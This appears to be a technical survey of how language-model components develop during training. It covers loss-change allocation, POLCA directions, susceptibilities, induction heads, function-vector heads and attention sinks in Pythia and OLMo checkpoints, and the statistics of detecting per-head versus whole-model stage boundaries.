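A weight's share of the loss change is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, multiplied by how far the weight moved. If the slope is −2 and the weight grows by 0.01, its share is −0.02, so its movement lowered the loss. A weight that does not move has a share of zero. The slope is calculated over the whole training set, although the training step used only a small batch.

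Unlike the LLCs of parts, the shares add up to the total, so summing them over a layer or a head gives that part its own loss curve. The formula is exact only for very small steps, because the slope changes during a step. In the networks that Lan and colleagues tested, it overstated the total fall in loss by 75 percent to more than 4,000 percent. They reduced the error to less than 0.3 percent by replacing the starting slope with a weighted average of the slopes at the start, middle and end of the step.

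On an average step, only 50 to 58 percent of the weights with a nonzero share lowered the loss. In a residual network trained on small photographs with stochastic gradient descent, the first and last layers raised the loss over training, while every other layer lowered it. Freezing the last layer at its random starting values lowered the final training loss.

If all layers learned at the same moments, a whole-model curve would show when each one changed. Lan and colleagues tested whether layers learn in sync, using a three-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. For each digit and each layer, they took the 20 largest single-step peaks in learning. On average, 9.4 of these peaks occurred at the same step in all three layers. When they shifted each layer's peaks at random by up to two steps, the average fell to 0.4.

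This synchrony supports using whole-model signals, but only at the scale of single steps. Two layers could peak on the same steps even if one did most of its learning early in training and the other late. Every layer also learns from the same batch at each step, so an unusually informative batch could produce a peak in all of them. Lan and colleagues studied only image classifiers and noted that transformers might behave differently.

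### From single weights to directions

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, adapted the method to look for abrupt improvements hidden by the average loss, which can look smooth when abrupt drops happen at different times. Their version, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), splits the loss by predicted token and by direction in weight space, rather than by single weight. Each direction combines many weights in fixed proportions.

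1. They choose the directions. At each of a series of checkpoints, they find the direction in which the training loss curves most, which is the top eigenvector of the Hessian. They first exclude the directions from earlier checkpoints, so that each new one is at right angles to the rest.
2. They attribute each token's change in loss to each direction, from one checkpoint to the next.
3. They add up these amounts over training, which gives a curve called the projected loss for each token and direction. They discard any direction along which the average projected loss rises over training. Within each remaining direction, they also discard the tokens whose own projected loss rises.
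4. They group the curves by shape, using a clustering method that leaves outliers unassigned. Each direction has its own clusters, so a token that requires two skills can belong to a different group for each.
5. They date the breakthrough in each curve by its peak acceleration.

The amount in step 2 is

POLCA(x, b) = g · m + ½ · c · m²

where g is the slope of the loss on token x along direction b, m is how far the weights moved along b, and c is the curvature of that token's loss along b. The first term is Loss Change Allocation for a direction instead of a weight. The second term allows for the change in slope during the move, which could be large because the method selects strongly curved directions.

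Calculating c exactly for every token would take too long, so Kangaslahti and colleagues scale the curvature for the whole dataset by how much the token's slope changed compared with the dataset's slope. This is close to multiplying m by the average of the token's slopes at the start and end of the move.

For a curve f, peak acceleration occurs at the step t where this expression is largest:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

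The formula compares the change over the next Δ steps with the change over the previous Δ steps, with Δ set to 100 in the addition experiment. Kangaslahti and colleagues describe the result as the start of a breakthrough. However, for a loss that drops and then levels off, the formula as written is largest near the end of the drop, so the training step it identifies depends on the sign of the curve.

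A group of tokens has a hidden breakthrough if its average date falls after τ, the step at which the ordinary loss curve becomes flat. This definition sets no minimum size for the improvement. Even a curve that contains only noise has a largest acceleration somewhere, and a date picked at random from a 10,000-step run would fall after step 1,000 nine times out of ten. A count of hidden breakthroughs therefore means little without a comparison.

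### Carrying in three-digit addition

The addition experiment allows such comparisons because the skills that each output digit requires are known in advance. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with 9.5 million weights to add two three-digit numbers. For 347 + 285, the model must output 0632. The tens digit is 3 rather than 2 because 7 + 5 carries a 1. They tracked 5,000 output digits from 1,250 problems. They added a new direction every 200 steps, for a total of 50.

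Clustering the digits by their ordinary loss curves largely separated them by position, because the model learns the thousands, hundreds, tens and ones at different times. It did not separate digits with a carry from digits without one. In the cluster with the highest share of carries, 51 percent of the digits had one. This is close to chance, since 45 percent of tens digits and 49.5 percent of hundreds digits involve a carry if the input digits are random.

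POLCA found carrying. Its best cluster was 97 percent carries and included 74 percent of the carries that the clustering had not set aside as outliers. The table compares several ways of producing the curves, with τ set to 1,000.

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Change in ordinary loss | 52% | 0% |
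| Loss Change Allocation, 50 largest weights | 79% | 1.9% |
| Squared slope along the POLCA directions | 66% | 28.4% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with directions from checkpoints in shuffled order | 86% | 30.4% |
| POLCA without the curvature term | 95% | 30.7% |
| Full POLCA | 97% | 35.5% |

Random directions found a cluster with 90 percent carries, so recognizing carrying as a separate skill does not depend much on the Hessian. Part of the advantage over the ordinary loss may come from having many directions to search, each with its own set of clusters. The choice of directions matters much more for the late breakthroughs, since only 3.1 percent of clusters showed a late breakthrough when the directions were random.

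The selected directions may show more late breakthroughs because the model learns along them. But weights also tend to oscillate along strongly curved directions, and Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that the very top eigenvectors probably reflect this oscillation. Their filter removes directions in which the average loss rises overall, but weights can still oscillate along the directions that remain. The share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough is therefore weaker evidence than the carry cluster, which matches a skill that the method was given no information about.

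### Grammatical patterns in English

For English, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with 40 million weights on Wikipedia and tracked 12,600 tokens. They started with 30 directions and discarded four because the average projected loss rose. Twenty-two of the remaining 26 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label, meaning that one or two parts of speech covered at least 70 percent of the tokens at each labeled position.

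One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Its projected loss changed abruptly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens stayed smooth. Along another direction, one cluster contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, and another contained similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Their projected losses moved in opposite directions, so averaging them cancels part of the change. Clusters based on the ordinary loss showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

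These results are harder to check than those for addition, because nobody knows in advance which skills the model should learn. Kangaslahti and colleagues refined the automatic labels by hand after reading the ten examples closest to the center of each cluster. A grammatical label shows that the tokens have something in common, but not that the model acquired a single ability at the breakthrough.

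### Why a direction is not a component

A POLCA direction usually combines weights from many heads and layers, so a breakthrough along it does not show which head changed and cannot be matched directly with a boundary in one head's LLC curve. Summing Loss Change Allocation over all the weights of one head would give a closer comparison. The addition experiment used 50 individual weights instead.

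Splitting the loss by direction can also create an abrupt change that is absent from the loss itself. Suppose the loss falls by 1 for each unit that weight w₁ grows and does not depend on w₂. If w₁ grows by 1 at every step, the loss falls by 1 per step. If we split this change along the diagonal directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 instead of the two weights, and w₂ moves by f during a step, the first-order shares are −(1 + f)/2 and −(1 − f)/2. A sudden change in f therefore changes both shares abruptly, while their sum stays at −1.

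The two shares always add up to −1. But if f jumps from 0 to 3, the first share goes from −0.5 to −2 and the second from −0.5 to +1. These abrupt changes come entirely from a weight that has no influence on the loss. Treating a breakthrough along a direction as something the model has learned therefore requires further evidence, such as the match with carrying.

The total change in loss is only a limited check on the split, because fifty directions cover very little of a 9.5-million-dimensional space and their shares need not add up to the whole change. Kangaslahti and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that much of training takes place in a small subspace, and say the best choice of directions is an open question. They also expect larger models to require directions that take less compute to find, and fewer checkpoints, which would make breakthroughs harder to date.

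### The susceptibility of a component

Susceptibilities, which Baker and colleagues introduced, do refer to named components. For a component C and a token y that follows the text x, the susceptibility is

χ(C; x, y) = −Cov[ φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w) ]

Here w stands for weights sampled near the checkpoint, L is the average loss, and ℓ_xy is the loss on predicting y after x. The quantity φ_C is the rise in average loss when only the weights of C have moved. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

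The formula comes from calculating how the average of φ_C would change if y followed x slightly more often in the data. If a small extra share h of such cases is added, the sampling probability of each w is multiplied by exp(−nβh · (ℓ_xy − L)). For small h, this changes the average of φ_C by −nβh times the covariance, and dividing by nβh gives χ. The calculation needs no new samples for the altered data, so a component's samples can be reused for every token.

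For example, let C have a single weight w whose sampled values follow a standard normal distribution, with φ_C = w². If the loss on a token exceeds the average loss by c·w², the covariance is 2c and the susceptibility is −2c. A token whose loss rises more than average when C changes therefore has a negative susceptibility, which Baker and colleagues interpret as C helping to predict that token. They interpret a positive susceptibility as C making the token less likely.

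A susceptibility is a kind of rate of change of the LLC and is estimated with the same kind of sampler, so it offers a less independent check than POLCA. Baker and colleagues say that the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities is still poorly understood. But they found that a token's susceptibilities correlate very little with its loss or with the effect of ablation on that loss, so susceptibilities add information those two measures lack.

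### What develops in the five-stage model

*Embryology of a Language Model* tracks susceptibilities through the training of the two-layer language model. Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one per attention head, so it can be treated as a point in a 16-dimensional space. The paper plots 260,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text on a plane using UMAP, a method designed to keep near neighbors together. The main figures show steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, and separate curves show the average susceptibility of each kind of token over training.

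A single pattern in which all heads rise and fall together explains 98.8 percent of the variance at step 900 and 95.2 percent at the end of training. Only the small remainder, which comes from differences between heads, could reveal a local change.

Induction is visible in this remainder. In both layers, the average susceptibility of induction tokens is small and negative until about step 2,000, when it starts to rise slowly. It begins to rise rapidly shortly before step 10,000. The second-largest pattern of variation, which separates the induction circuit from the other heads, explains 2.3 percent of the variance among induction tokens at step 9,000 and 6.4 percent at step 17,500.

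Another structure, which *Embryology of a Language Model* calls the spacing fin, was previously unknown. Starting at about step 1,000, the average susceptibility of spaces, line breaks and tabs falls in both layers. By step 9,000, spaces that follow a run of other spaces have formed a separate group in the picture, which later becomes the fin. Tokens farther out along the fin tend to follow longer runs of spaces, so the model may be counting them. No one has worked out how it would do so. *Patterning* (2026) reports that changing the training data can stunt the fin.

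| Change in susceptibilities | Time | Nearest boundary in the whole-model LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing tokens start to shift | about step 1,000 | step 900 |
| Induction tokens start a slow rise | about step 2,000 | none close by |
| Induction tokens rise rapidly | shortly before step 10,000 | step 8,500 |
| Fin joins the main body at one end | visible by step 17,500 | step 17,000, but the date is uncertain |
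| Fin joins the main body at the other end | between steps 17,500 and 49,900 | none in that interval |

The slow rise at about step 2,000 is the best candidate for a hidden boundary. It falls well inside LM2, where the whole-model LLC has no plateau. Composition scores between the previous-token heads and the induction heads also start to increase at about this step, and computing them doesn't require a sampler. But the rise is gradual, so it marks the start of a long development rather than an abrupt change.

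The whole-model LLC has a boundary at almost the same step as the start of the spacing structure, so this start is not hidden in the same sense. The susceptibilities suggest that the model begins to treat spaces differently at about the time it moves from token pairs to longer sequences, which could not be inferred from the LLC curve alone.

The changes in LM5 are weaker evidence. UMAP can distort distances, so the fin could join the main body in the picture without any sudden change in the model. The fin also depends on small differences, since it is not visible in the three largest patterns of variation and no later pattern explains more than 0.33 percent of the variance. All four training runs develop a fin, but in two of them it never separates from the main body in the pictures.

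### Larger models

Susceptibilities separate many more kinds of token in a larger model. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed them for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters. A token with several uses can appear in several clusters. For instance, an asterisk that means multiplication falls in a different cluster from one that formats text. About half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia-70M.

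The same groups of tokens stayed closer together than random groups in every larger model tested, up to 1.4 billion weights, but clustering the larger models from scratch produced only 241 to 358 clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder in larger models, or that clusters blur as a model responds to more patterns. Fewer clusters therefore need not mean that a larger model has learned less.

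Gordon and colleagues examined trained models, so they cannot say when the clusters formed. Measuring the 510 groups at successive checkpoints would show whether they appear one by one or in a few waves. Clear boundaries in a whole-model curve would be likely only if the groups appear in waves.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* follows a larger model, Pythia-1B, through training. It uses the trace of the Fisher information matrix to measure the curvature of each of the model's 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks at 154 checkpoints, on artificial strings of brackets.

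The curves for different parts were very similar, with a median rank correlation of 0.91 between pairs of parts, compared with 0.47 for the effects of ablation. In most parts, the trace fell to about a tenth of its early value and rose again late in training. A large turn in one part's curvature is therefore likely to appear in the whole model too, though small local departures are still possible.

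A change in a part's curvature is also weak evidence that the part itself has changed. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* divided each change in curvature among the part's own weights, the weights before it and the weights after it. The part's own weights accounted for only 21 percent. The late rise in curvature came entirely from the weights before the part, which alter its input, while changes in its own weights slightly reduced its curvature.

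Sampling is a further problem for LLCs and susceptibilities at this scale. In Pythia-1B, SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. The estimates therefore described a wide region around the checkpoint rather than its immediate surroundings. When the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the loss had almost no influence on the samples, so the estimates mainly reflected the pull.

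## When attention heads form in larger released models

These sampling problems make it hard to follow a single head's LLC through the training of a large model, so most of the evidence on when heads form in such models comes from attention patterns and ablation at public checkpoints. Pythia, a family of language models trained on the Pile, has 154 public checkpoints for each model size: step 0, each power of two from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step up to the last, 143,000. Checkpoints are also public for OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which were trained on a different text collection, DCLM.

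These series have few checkpoints early in training. Pythia has only three public checkpoints between steps 500 and 2,500, when induction heads appear. Those three, at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, are too few to locate a plateau. By comparison, the LLC curve of the two-layer model has a value every 100 steps, so stage LM4 alone covers about 85 values.

### The appearance of induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, examined seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. To score a head for induction, they gave the model the same 50 random tokens twice in a row. At each token of the second copy, they measured how much attention the head gave to the token that had followed it in the first copy. In every model, the scores of the strongest heads rose sharply at about step 1,000, then levelled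 off or declined slightly.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, using eight to ten checkpoints of each. The test sequences contain a random pair of tokens, A and B, and later A again. A head's induction selectivity is the attention it gives to B from the second A, divided by a baseline for the other positions. Heads with a selectivity above 50 count as induction heads.

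In the main series for Pythia 1B, the selectivity of head 4:4 (head 4 of layer 4) rose from 3.9 at step 512 to 172 at step 3,000, the next checkpoint in the series. In a separate measurement at step 1,000, the most selective head had already reached 125. When Xu replaced the true target with randomly chosen positions, no value at that step exceeded 7.3. Pythia 1B therefore had at least one clear induction head by step 1,000, which agrees with Yin and Steinhardt. It is unknown how abruptly this happened, because there is no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000.

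Step 1,000 corresponds to about 2 billion tokens. OLMo 1B had an induction head by 10 billion tokens at the latest. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights for any one token. Its induction heads formed before its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, which already had at least five of them.

The participation ratio of a head's output also changed before the head's attention pattern did. This ratio is roughly the number of independent directions that the output occupies over many inputs. For head 4:4, it rose from 2.6 at step 64 to 27 at step 256, when the head still showed no induction. It then fell to 13 at step 512 and rose to 48 by step 3,000. In all three models, Xu found a raised ratio at or before the formation of every final induction head examined. The two-layer model's composition scores also rose well before its induction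 heads attended in the expected way, so a long preparation may be common. But heads with other roles also have high participation ratios, so the ratio doesn't predict which role a head will take.

### The loss bump of 2022

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads appeared in small transformers just as the loss curve showed a bump and in-context learning suddenly improved. This became the standard example of a change in a few heads that is visible in a whole-model curve.

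Later evidence for the bump is mixed. In the two-layer model, the LLC and the Hessian trace clearly show when induction heads start to form, but the loss does not. For the larger models, neither Yin and Steinhardt nor Xu plots the training loss beside the head scores, so their results cannot show whether the loss of Pythia or OLMo bends when induction heads appear. Even if they did plot it, a small bump might be hard to recognize at step 1,000, less than 1 percent of the way through training, because the loss is presumably still falling fast.

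The link to in-context learning has held up better, but it depends on how one measures such learning. Olsson and colleagues used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, as in the two-layer model. Many other researchers use few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers when the prompt includes several worked examples. Yin and Steinhardt gave ten examples and found that accuracy began to improve around when induction heads appeared, then kept improving throughout training.

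Ablating heads in the fully trained models affected the two measures differently. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads did, as long as the heads most important for representing the task were kept. In models above 345 million weights, the same removal affected the difference between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing the task heads did, though the gap narrowed with size. In the smallest models, removing either type affected this difference no more than removing random heads did.

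The rise in few-shot accuracy near step 1,000 is therefore a whole-model change that coincides with the new induction heads but may not depend on them. Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads only in final checkpoints, so induction heads may also have supported few-shot accuracy early on, before other heads made them unnecessary.

### Heads that represent a task

Function-vector heads are the task heads in these ablations. If a prompt lists ten words, each followed by its opposite, the outputs of these heads contain a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal state on another prompt can make the model produce opposites even when that prompt has no useful examples.

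To find such heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers among a prompt's examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts for that task, and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer. A head's score is its average gain over 37 tasks.

The strongest function-vector heads emerged at about step 16,000, 11 percent of the way through training. Their scores then increased gradually until the end. This timing was similar across the seven Pythia sizes, although the scores in the 70-million-weight model stayed very low. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the scores of the top 2 percent of heads, so the averages for the smaller models include few heads. The top 2 percent is about 20 heads in the largest Pythia they studied and one in the smallest.

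A gradual rise like this can be real specialization without being a stage boundary. Suppose a head's score grows by the same amount with every doubling of the step count between steps 16,000 and 143,000, a little over three doublings. By the end, the head has a role it did not have at the start. But the slope of its curve is constant over that range when steps are plotted on a logarithmic scale, so a search for boundaries would find only the start of the rise.

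Even the start can be dated only approximately, because a slowly growing score is visible only once it exceeds the noise, and the eight checkpoints are far apart. Averaging over several heads could also hide abrupt changes that happened at different times. Yin and Steinhardt also plotted the heads individually and describe gradual changes there, but eight points per curve are too few to show a series of small jumps.

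Few-shot accuracy is the natural whole-model signal to compare with these heads, because removing them from the trained models lowers it far more than removing induction heads does. Accuracy was already rising by step 16,000, and Yin and Steinhardt report no separate change in its trend at that step. Training loss is less likely to show a change, because prompts with several worked examples are presumably rare in the Pile.

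Around step 1,000, many of the strongest function-vector heads reached induction scores similar to those of dedicated induction heads. These scores fell as the heads' function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction serves as a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism.

They also consider another explanation, in which function-vector heads combine induction with some further mechanism. A head would then gain a new role while keeping its old one, and its induction score would fall because its attention is spread over more uses. This explanation does not easily account for the heads with high function-vector scores and low induction scores, because removing them still greatly reduces few-shot accuracy. However, the stepping-stone account is also incomplete, since some function-vector heads never had high induction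 scores.

Each score measures a role that researchers defined in advance. A falling induction score therefore shows that a head attends less in that way, but the score alone cannot show what the head does instead.

### Attention sinks

The largest change in any of these models involves attention sinks, which are heads that give much of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Xu classed a head as a sink if its selectivity for the first token was above 30 and higher than for any other pattern.

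In OLMo 1B, none of the 256 heads was a sink after 52 billion tokens, 19 were after 117 billion, and 180 were after 264 billion. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition, but "sharp" needs some care because the last two checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half the length of Pythia 1B's entire training. Even allowing for this spacing, sinks formed faster in OLMo. Their share of heads rose by about 54 percentage points per doubling of training length between those checkpoints, while in Pythia 1B the average rise between two checkpoints in the series never exceeded about 11 points per doubling. OLMoE also acquired its sinks gradually, although it was trained on the same text collection as OLMo.

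Sinks and induction heads form in separate events. OLMo had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but its share of sinks did not pass one half until the 264-billion-token checkpoint. OLMoE had three induction heads by 20 billion tokens, and its share of sinks passed one half at 419 billion.

Layers also acquired sinks at different times, which the total doesn't show. In OLMo, the first sink appeared in layer 4 by 10 billion tokens, although that layer had none at the checkpoints Xu tabulates for 2 and 52 billion. Layer 2 had none until 264 billion. In Pythia, the first sinks appeared in the middle and later layers at step 3,000, and layers 0 to 3 never acquired any. Layer 4 went from no sinks to sinks in seven of its eight heads between steps 3,000 and 10,000, but a count for the whole model would show one gradual rise.

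More than 60 percent of the heads in OLMo changed class between two checkpoints in the series, so if any change in heads affects whole-model signals, this one should. Xu did not measure the loss, the curvature or the LLC. Estimating them at additional checkpoints between 117 and 264 billion tokens would be a good test. A head that attends only to the first token carries nearly the same information to every position, so many of its weights may matter less and the LLC could fall.

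The heads may have changed less than the count suggests, because Xu classified them on sequences of random tokens. These sequences contain few opening brackets, so a head that still attends to brackets in ordinary text might attend to the first token by default and be counted as a sink. Xu leaves open whether the timing would be the same on natural text.

### Induction heads that change roles

The first induction heads to form are often not the ones that remain at the end of training. Xu compared the induction heads at the checkpoint where they first appeared with those in the final model. The two sets shared only a third of their combined heads in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 29 percent in OLMoE. OLMo only gained heads, while the other two models also lost some. In OLMoE, the selectivity scores of the two most selective early heads fell from 165 to 3 and from 156 to 1.

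A head that becomes less selective could still contribute to induction. To check this, Xu set the outputs of the declining heads to zero and measured how often the model still predicted B after the second A.

| Heads removed | Change in accuracy at formation | Change in accuracy at the end | Final role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, three declining heads | −10.2 points | +0.3 points | attention sinks |
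| OLMoE, all declining heads | −10.3 points | −4.0 points | mixed |
| OLMoE, head 6:1 alone | not reported | −3.1 points | duplicate-token head |
| OLMoE, head 10:2 alone | not reported | −0.3 points | attention sink |

The heads that became sinks were no longer part of the induction circuit. Head 6:1 had become a duplicate-token head, which attends from a token to its own previous occurrence. Finding that occurrence is part of induction, so the head kept contributing although its induction selectivity was close to 1. Another OLMoE head, 3:15, was not selective for induction at any checkpoint, but removing it still caused a 3.2-point drop. Identifying induction heads by their attention patterns alone can therefore miss heads that matter for induction.

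Xu concludes that the ability to do induction is stable while the heads behind it change. The ablation figures support the claim about changing heads better than the claim about stable ability. Removing three heads at formation lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, so accuracy must have been at least 10.2 percent then. By the final checkpoint it was only about 4 to 5 percent, less than half as high. Whole-model accuracy on this artificial test may therefore have changed along with the heads, but without accuracy figures for the checkpoints in between, we can't tell whether it fell when the heads changed roles.

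If one head replaced another, the change would be easy to miss in the loss, as in the earlier example of two heads that together supply a fixed total. Each of the three models comes from a single training run. Xu expects that turnover is general but that the particular heads differ from run to run.

### Local and whole-model curves in Pythia-1B

Only one of these studies followed something like an LLC for every part of a billion-weight model. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* avoids the sampler by working from the curvature of each part in many directions, at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B. If the curvatures are μ₁, μ₂ and so on, the estimate is

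½ · Σ sμᵢ / (1 + sμᵢ)

where s sets how strongly the data count relative to the pull towards the checkpoint. This is the earlier formula for one weight with a pull, summed over directions, and it mainly counts the steep ones.

In Pythia-1B, the sum does not level off with increasing s, which it would do if the model had a clear division between steep and flat directions. Each tenfold increase in s raises the estimate about fourfold over the upper part of the main range, because there are always more directions of slightly lower curvature. The height of a part's curve therefore depends on the arbitrary choice of s, but how the curve changes over training can still be informative if s is fixed.

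To see what these curves respond to, the study compared them with ablation on artificial strings of brackets. It first identified 26 heads and feed-forward blocks that do most of the bracket matching. Changes in the estimate between neighboring checkpoints correlated moderately with changes in the effect of ablation for the other 118 components (0.47), but barely for these 26 (0.09).

The likely reason is that these parts become more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain. Their curvature increases, but the number of constrained directions barely changes. Changes in the curvature trace correlated better with changes in ablation effect, at 0.56 for the same 26 parts. This supports the suspicion, based on head 0:0 of the two-layer model, that an LLC can understate a head's growing importance.

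However, the trace is barely specific to individual parts. Across all 144 parts, changes in a part's trace correlated at 0.51 with changes in its own ablation effect and at 0.50 with the median ablation effect of all the parts.

The study has no usable whole-model LLC for comparison. It ran SGLD on all the weights together at every checkpoint, but the resulting estimate almost exactly mirrored the loss, with a correlation of about −0.99. At the final checkpoint, the sampled weights had a mean loss of 10.6 nats on closing brackets, compared with 1.4 for the checkpoint itself and 10.8 for a model that assigns equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the sampled weights are always nearly as bad as guessing, the gap between their loss and the checkpoint's grows whenever the checkpoint's loss falls, and the estimate grows with it. Agreement between this curve and the loss is therefore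 not evidence that a boundary is real.

The ablation results are more informative about whether local changes stay hidden. The study measured how strongly the model preferred the right closing bracket to a wrong one, then removed the eight heads of layer 0, together and one at a time.

| Step | Loss of preference, all eight removed together | Sum of losses, each removed alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.15 | −0.27 |
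| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000, the model relied heavily on the group of heads but on hardly any single head, so the heads could compensate for one another. By the end of training, the heads' separate effects added up to most of their joint effect. The intact model's preference for the right bracket was 3.55 at step 32,000 and 3.54 at step 143,000, so comparing the two checkpoints on this whole-model measure would not reveal that the heads had reorganized. Accuracy fluctuated between those steps, though, so the full curve may not have been flat.

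The LLC of the group does not clearly show this reorganization. The gap between the joint estimate and the sum of the separate ones grew from 2.1 percent at step 32,000 to 5.8 percent at the end of training. If heads that overlap less had more nearly additive LLCs, the gap should have shrunk. But at the settings used here, the estimate is close to a multiple of the curvature trace, which is always additive, so a small gap is weak evidence that the heads work independently.

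Among the three layer 7 heads that the study followed, the most important one also changed during training. On strings with two types of bracket, the model's preference depended most on head 7:4 at step 1,000, on 7:5 at step 3,000 and on 7:2 from step 5,000 onward. By step 32,000, removing 7:4 or 7:5 improved the result. The number of parts needed to recover 80 percent of the intact model's preference fell from 24 at step 1,000 to 13 at the end, with a slight rise along the way. This looks like slow consolidation and does not suggest a boundary at any particular step.

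### Which changes have a whole-model counterpart

| Change in heads | Models | Time | Whole-model measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads appear | seven Pythia models | about step 1,000 | few-shot accuracy starts to rise |
| Function-vector heads strengthen | seven Pythia models | from about step 16,000 | few-shot accuracy keeps rising, with no reported turn |
| Most heads become sinks | OLMo 1B | steps 56,000–126,000 | none measured |
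| Early induction heads lose their role | Pythia 1B, OLMoE | after formation | accuracy on an artificial induction test at least halves, at an unknown time |
| Layer 0 heads stop covering for one another | Pythia-1B | steps 32,000–143,000 | the same preference for the right bracket at both ends |

The appearance of induction heads is the only event here with a whole-model measure known to change at about the same time, and that measure is few-shot accuracy rather than the loss. The agreement across seven sizes makes a coincidence less likely, but all seven models come from one family and share the same training text, with only one run per size. Retraining the two-layer model from new random seeds revealed the hidden decline of its multigram heads. The Pythia and OLMo results here include no comparable set of repeated runs, so an event with no whole-model counterpart in one of these models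 might well have one in another.

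## Missed changes, false boundaries and the cost of measuring every head

The curve for a whole model can miss a change in one attention head. Measuring every head separately reduces this risk, but each extra curve is another chance to find a boundary where nothing changed. Which error is worse depends on the noise in the estimates, the number of heads and what someone plans to do with the result.

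### One curve or sixteen

Suppose noise produces a false boundary in 5 percent of single-head curves. If errors are independent across heads, the chance of at least one false boundary in sixteen curves is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 percent. For the 144 heads and feed-forward blocks of Pythia-1B, the chance is more than 99.9 percent, with about seven false boundaries on average.

The 5 percent figure is only an illustration. To measure how often sampling noise creates a boundary, researchers could estimate each curve twice from the same checkpoints, using different random seeds, and count the boundaries that appear in only one of the two estimates.

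Independence is also doubtful, because the curves for different heads come from the same checkpoints and often the same text. The chance of at least one false boundary would be 80 percent if the errors never coincided and 5 percent if they always did. But when errors coincide, several heads show a false boundary at the same step, which looks like confirmation.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of curves. Allowing each of sixteen heads an error rate of 0.31 percent keeps the overall rate at or below 5 percent, but misses more real changes. Suppose one head's LLC falls by 2.5 standard errors and the noise follows a bell curve. A test with a 5 percent error rate requires a fall of 1.64 standard errors and detects this change 80 percent of the time. The corrected test requires a fall of 2.73 standard errors and detects it only 41 percent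 of the time.

A whole-model test may do better or worse than testing each head separately, depending on how many heads change. Suppose the whole-model LLC is the sum of the sixteen heads' LLCs and their noise is independent. The standard error of the sum is then four times that of one head. If both methods have an overall false-alarm rate of about 5 percent, their chances of finding a change are as follows.

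| Change, in standard errors of one head | One whole-model curve | Sixteen head curves, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| One head falls by 2.5 | 15% | 41% |
| All sixteen heads fall by 0.625 each | 80% | 25% |

This comparison gives the sixteen curves sixteen times as much computation. With the same amount, the whole-model estimate could average sixteen times as many sampling chains, which would cut its standard error to a quarter and let it find the change in the single head 80 percent of the time. Sampling noise alone is therefore a poor reason to measure every head. The better reasons are problems that more sampling cannot solve: a rise elsewhere may offset the change, another head may do overlapping work, and a whole-model curve cannot show which head changed.

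Repeating the training run protects well against noise. If a head has a 5 percent chance of a false boundary in each of two independent runs, its chance of having one in both is 0.25 percent. The chance that this happens to at least one of sixteen heads is about 4 percent. Researchers have to match heads by type, because a head of the same type can have a different number in each run. The decline of the multigram heads recurred in every run, including those without LM3, so noise probably doesn't explain it. But repetition does not remove a bias that affects every run in the same way.

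A whole-model boundary can also be real when no single head shows one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, describes experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behavior. The heads' contributions were largely additive, and together they produced a sharp change in the model's performance.

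### Why a head's estimate can go wrong

Drift towards lower loss may have affected the estimates under the one-layer loss. It can also occur on ordinary text, because a head's weights are seldom at a minimum in mid-training. With nβ = 30, if changing only one head's weights could lower the loss by 0.05 nats, that head's estimate could be too low by up to about 1.5, almost as much as the whole-model LLC falls during LM3.

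This error is probably largest while a head is learning quickly. A burst of learning could therefore cause a trough in the head's curve even if its true LLC stayed the same. The trough would mark a real event, but it wouldn't mean that the head had become simpler.

The sampler can also fail. If the loss is quadratic, the gradient grows in proportion to the distance from the minimum, so a small enough step size is safe everywhere. For a loss of w⁴ the gradient grows with the cube of the distance. Without the noise and the pull, one SGLD step moves the weight from w to

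w · (1 − 2ηnβ · w²)

where η is the step size. If w² is greater than 1/(ηnβ), the step overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it than it began, and the next step overshoots by even more. A smaller step size moves this danger zone outwards but does not remove it.

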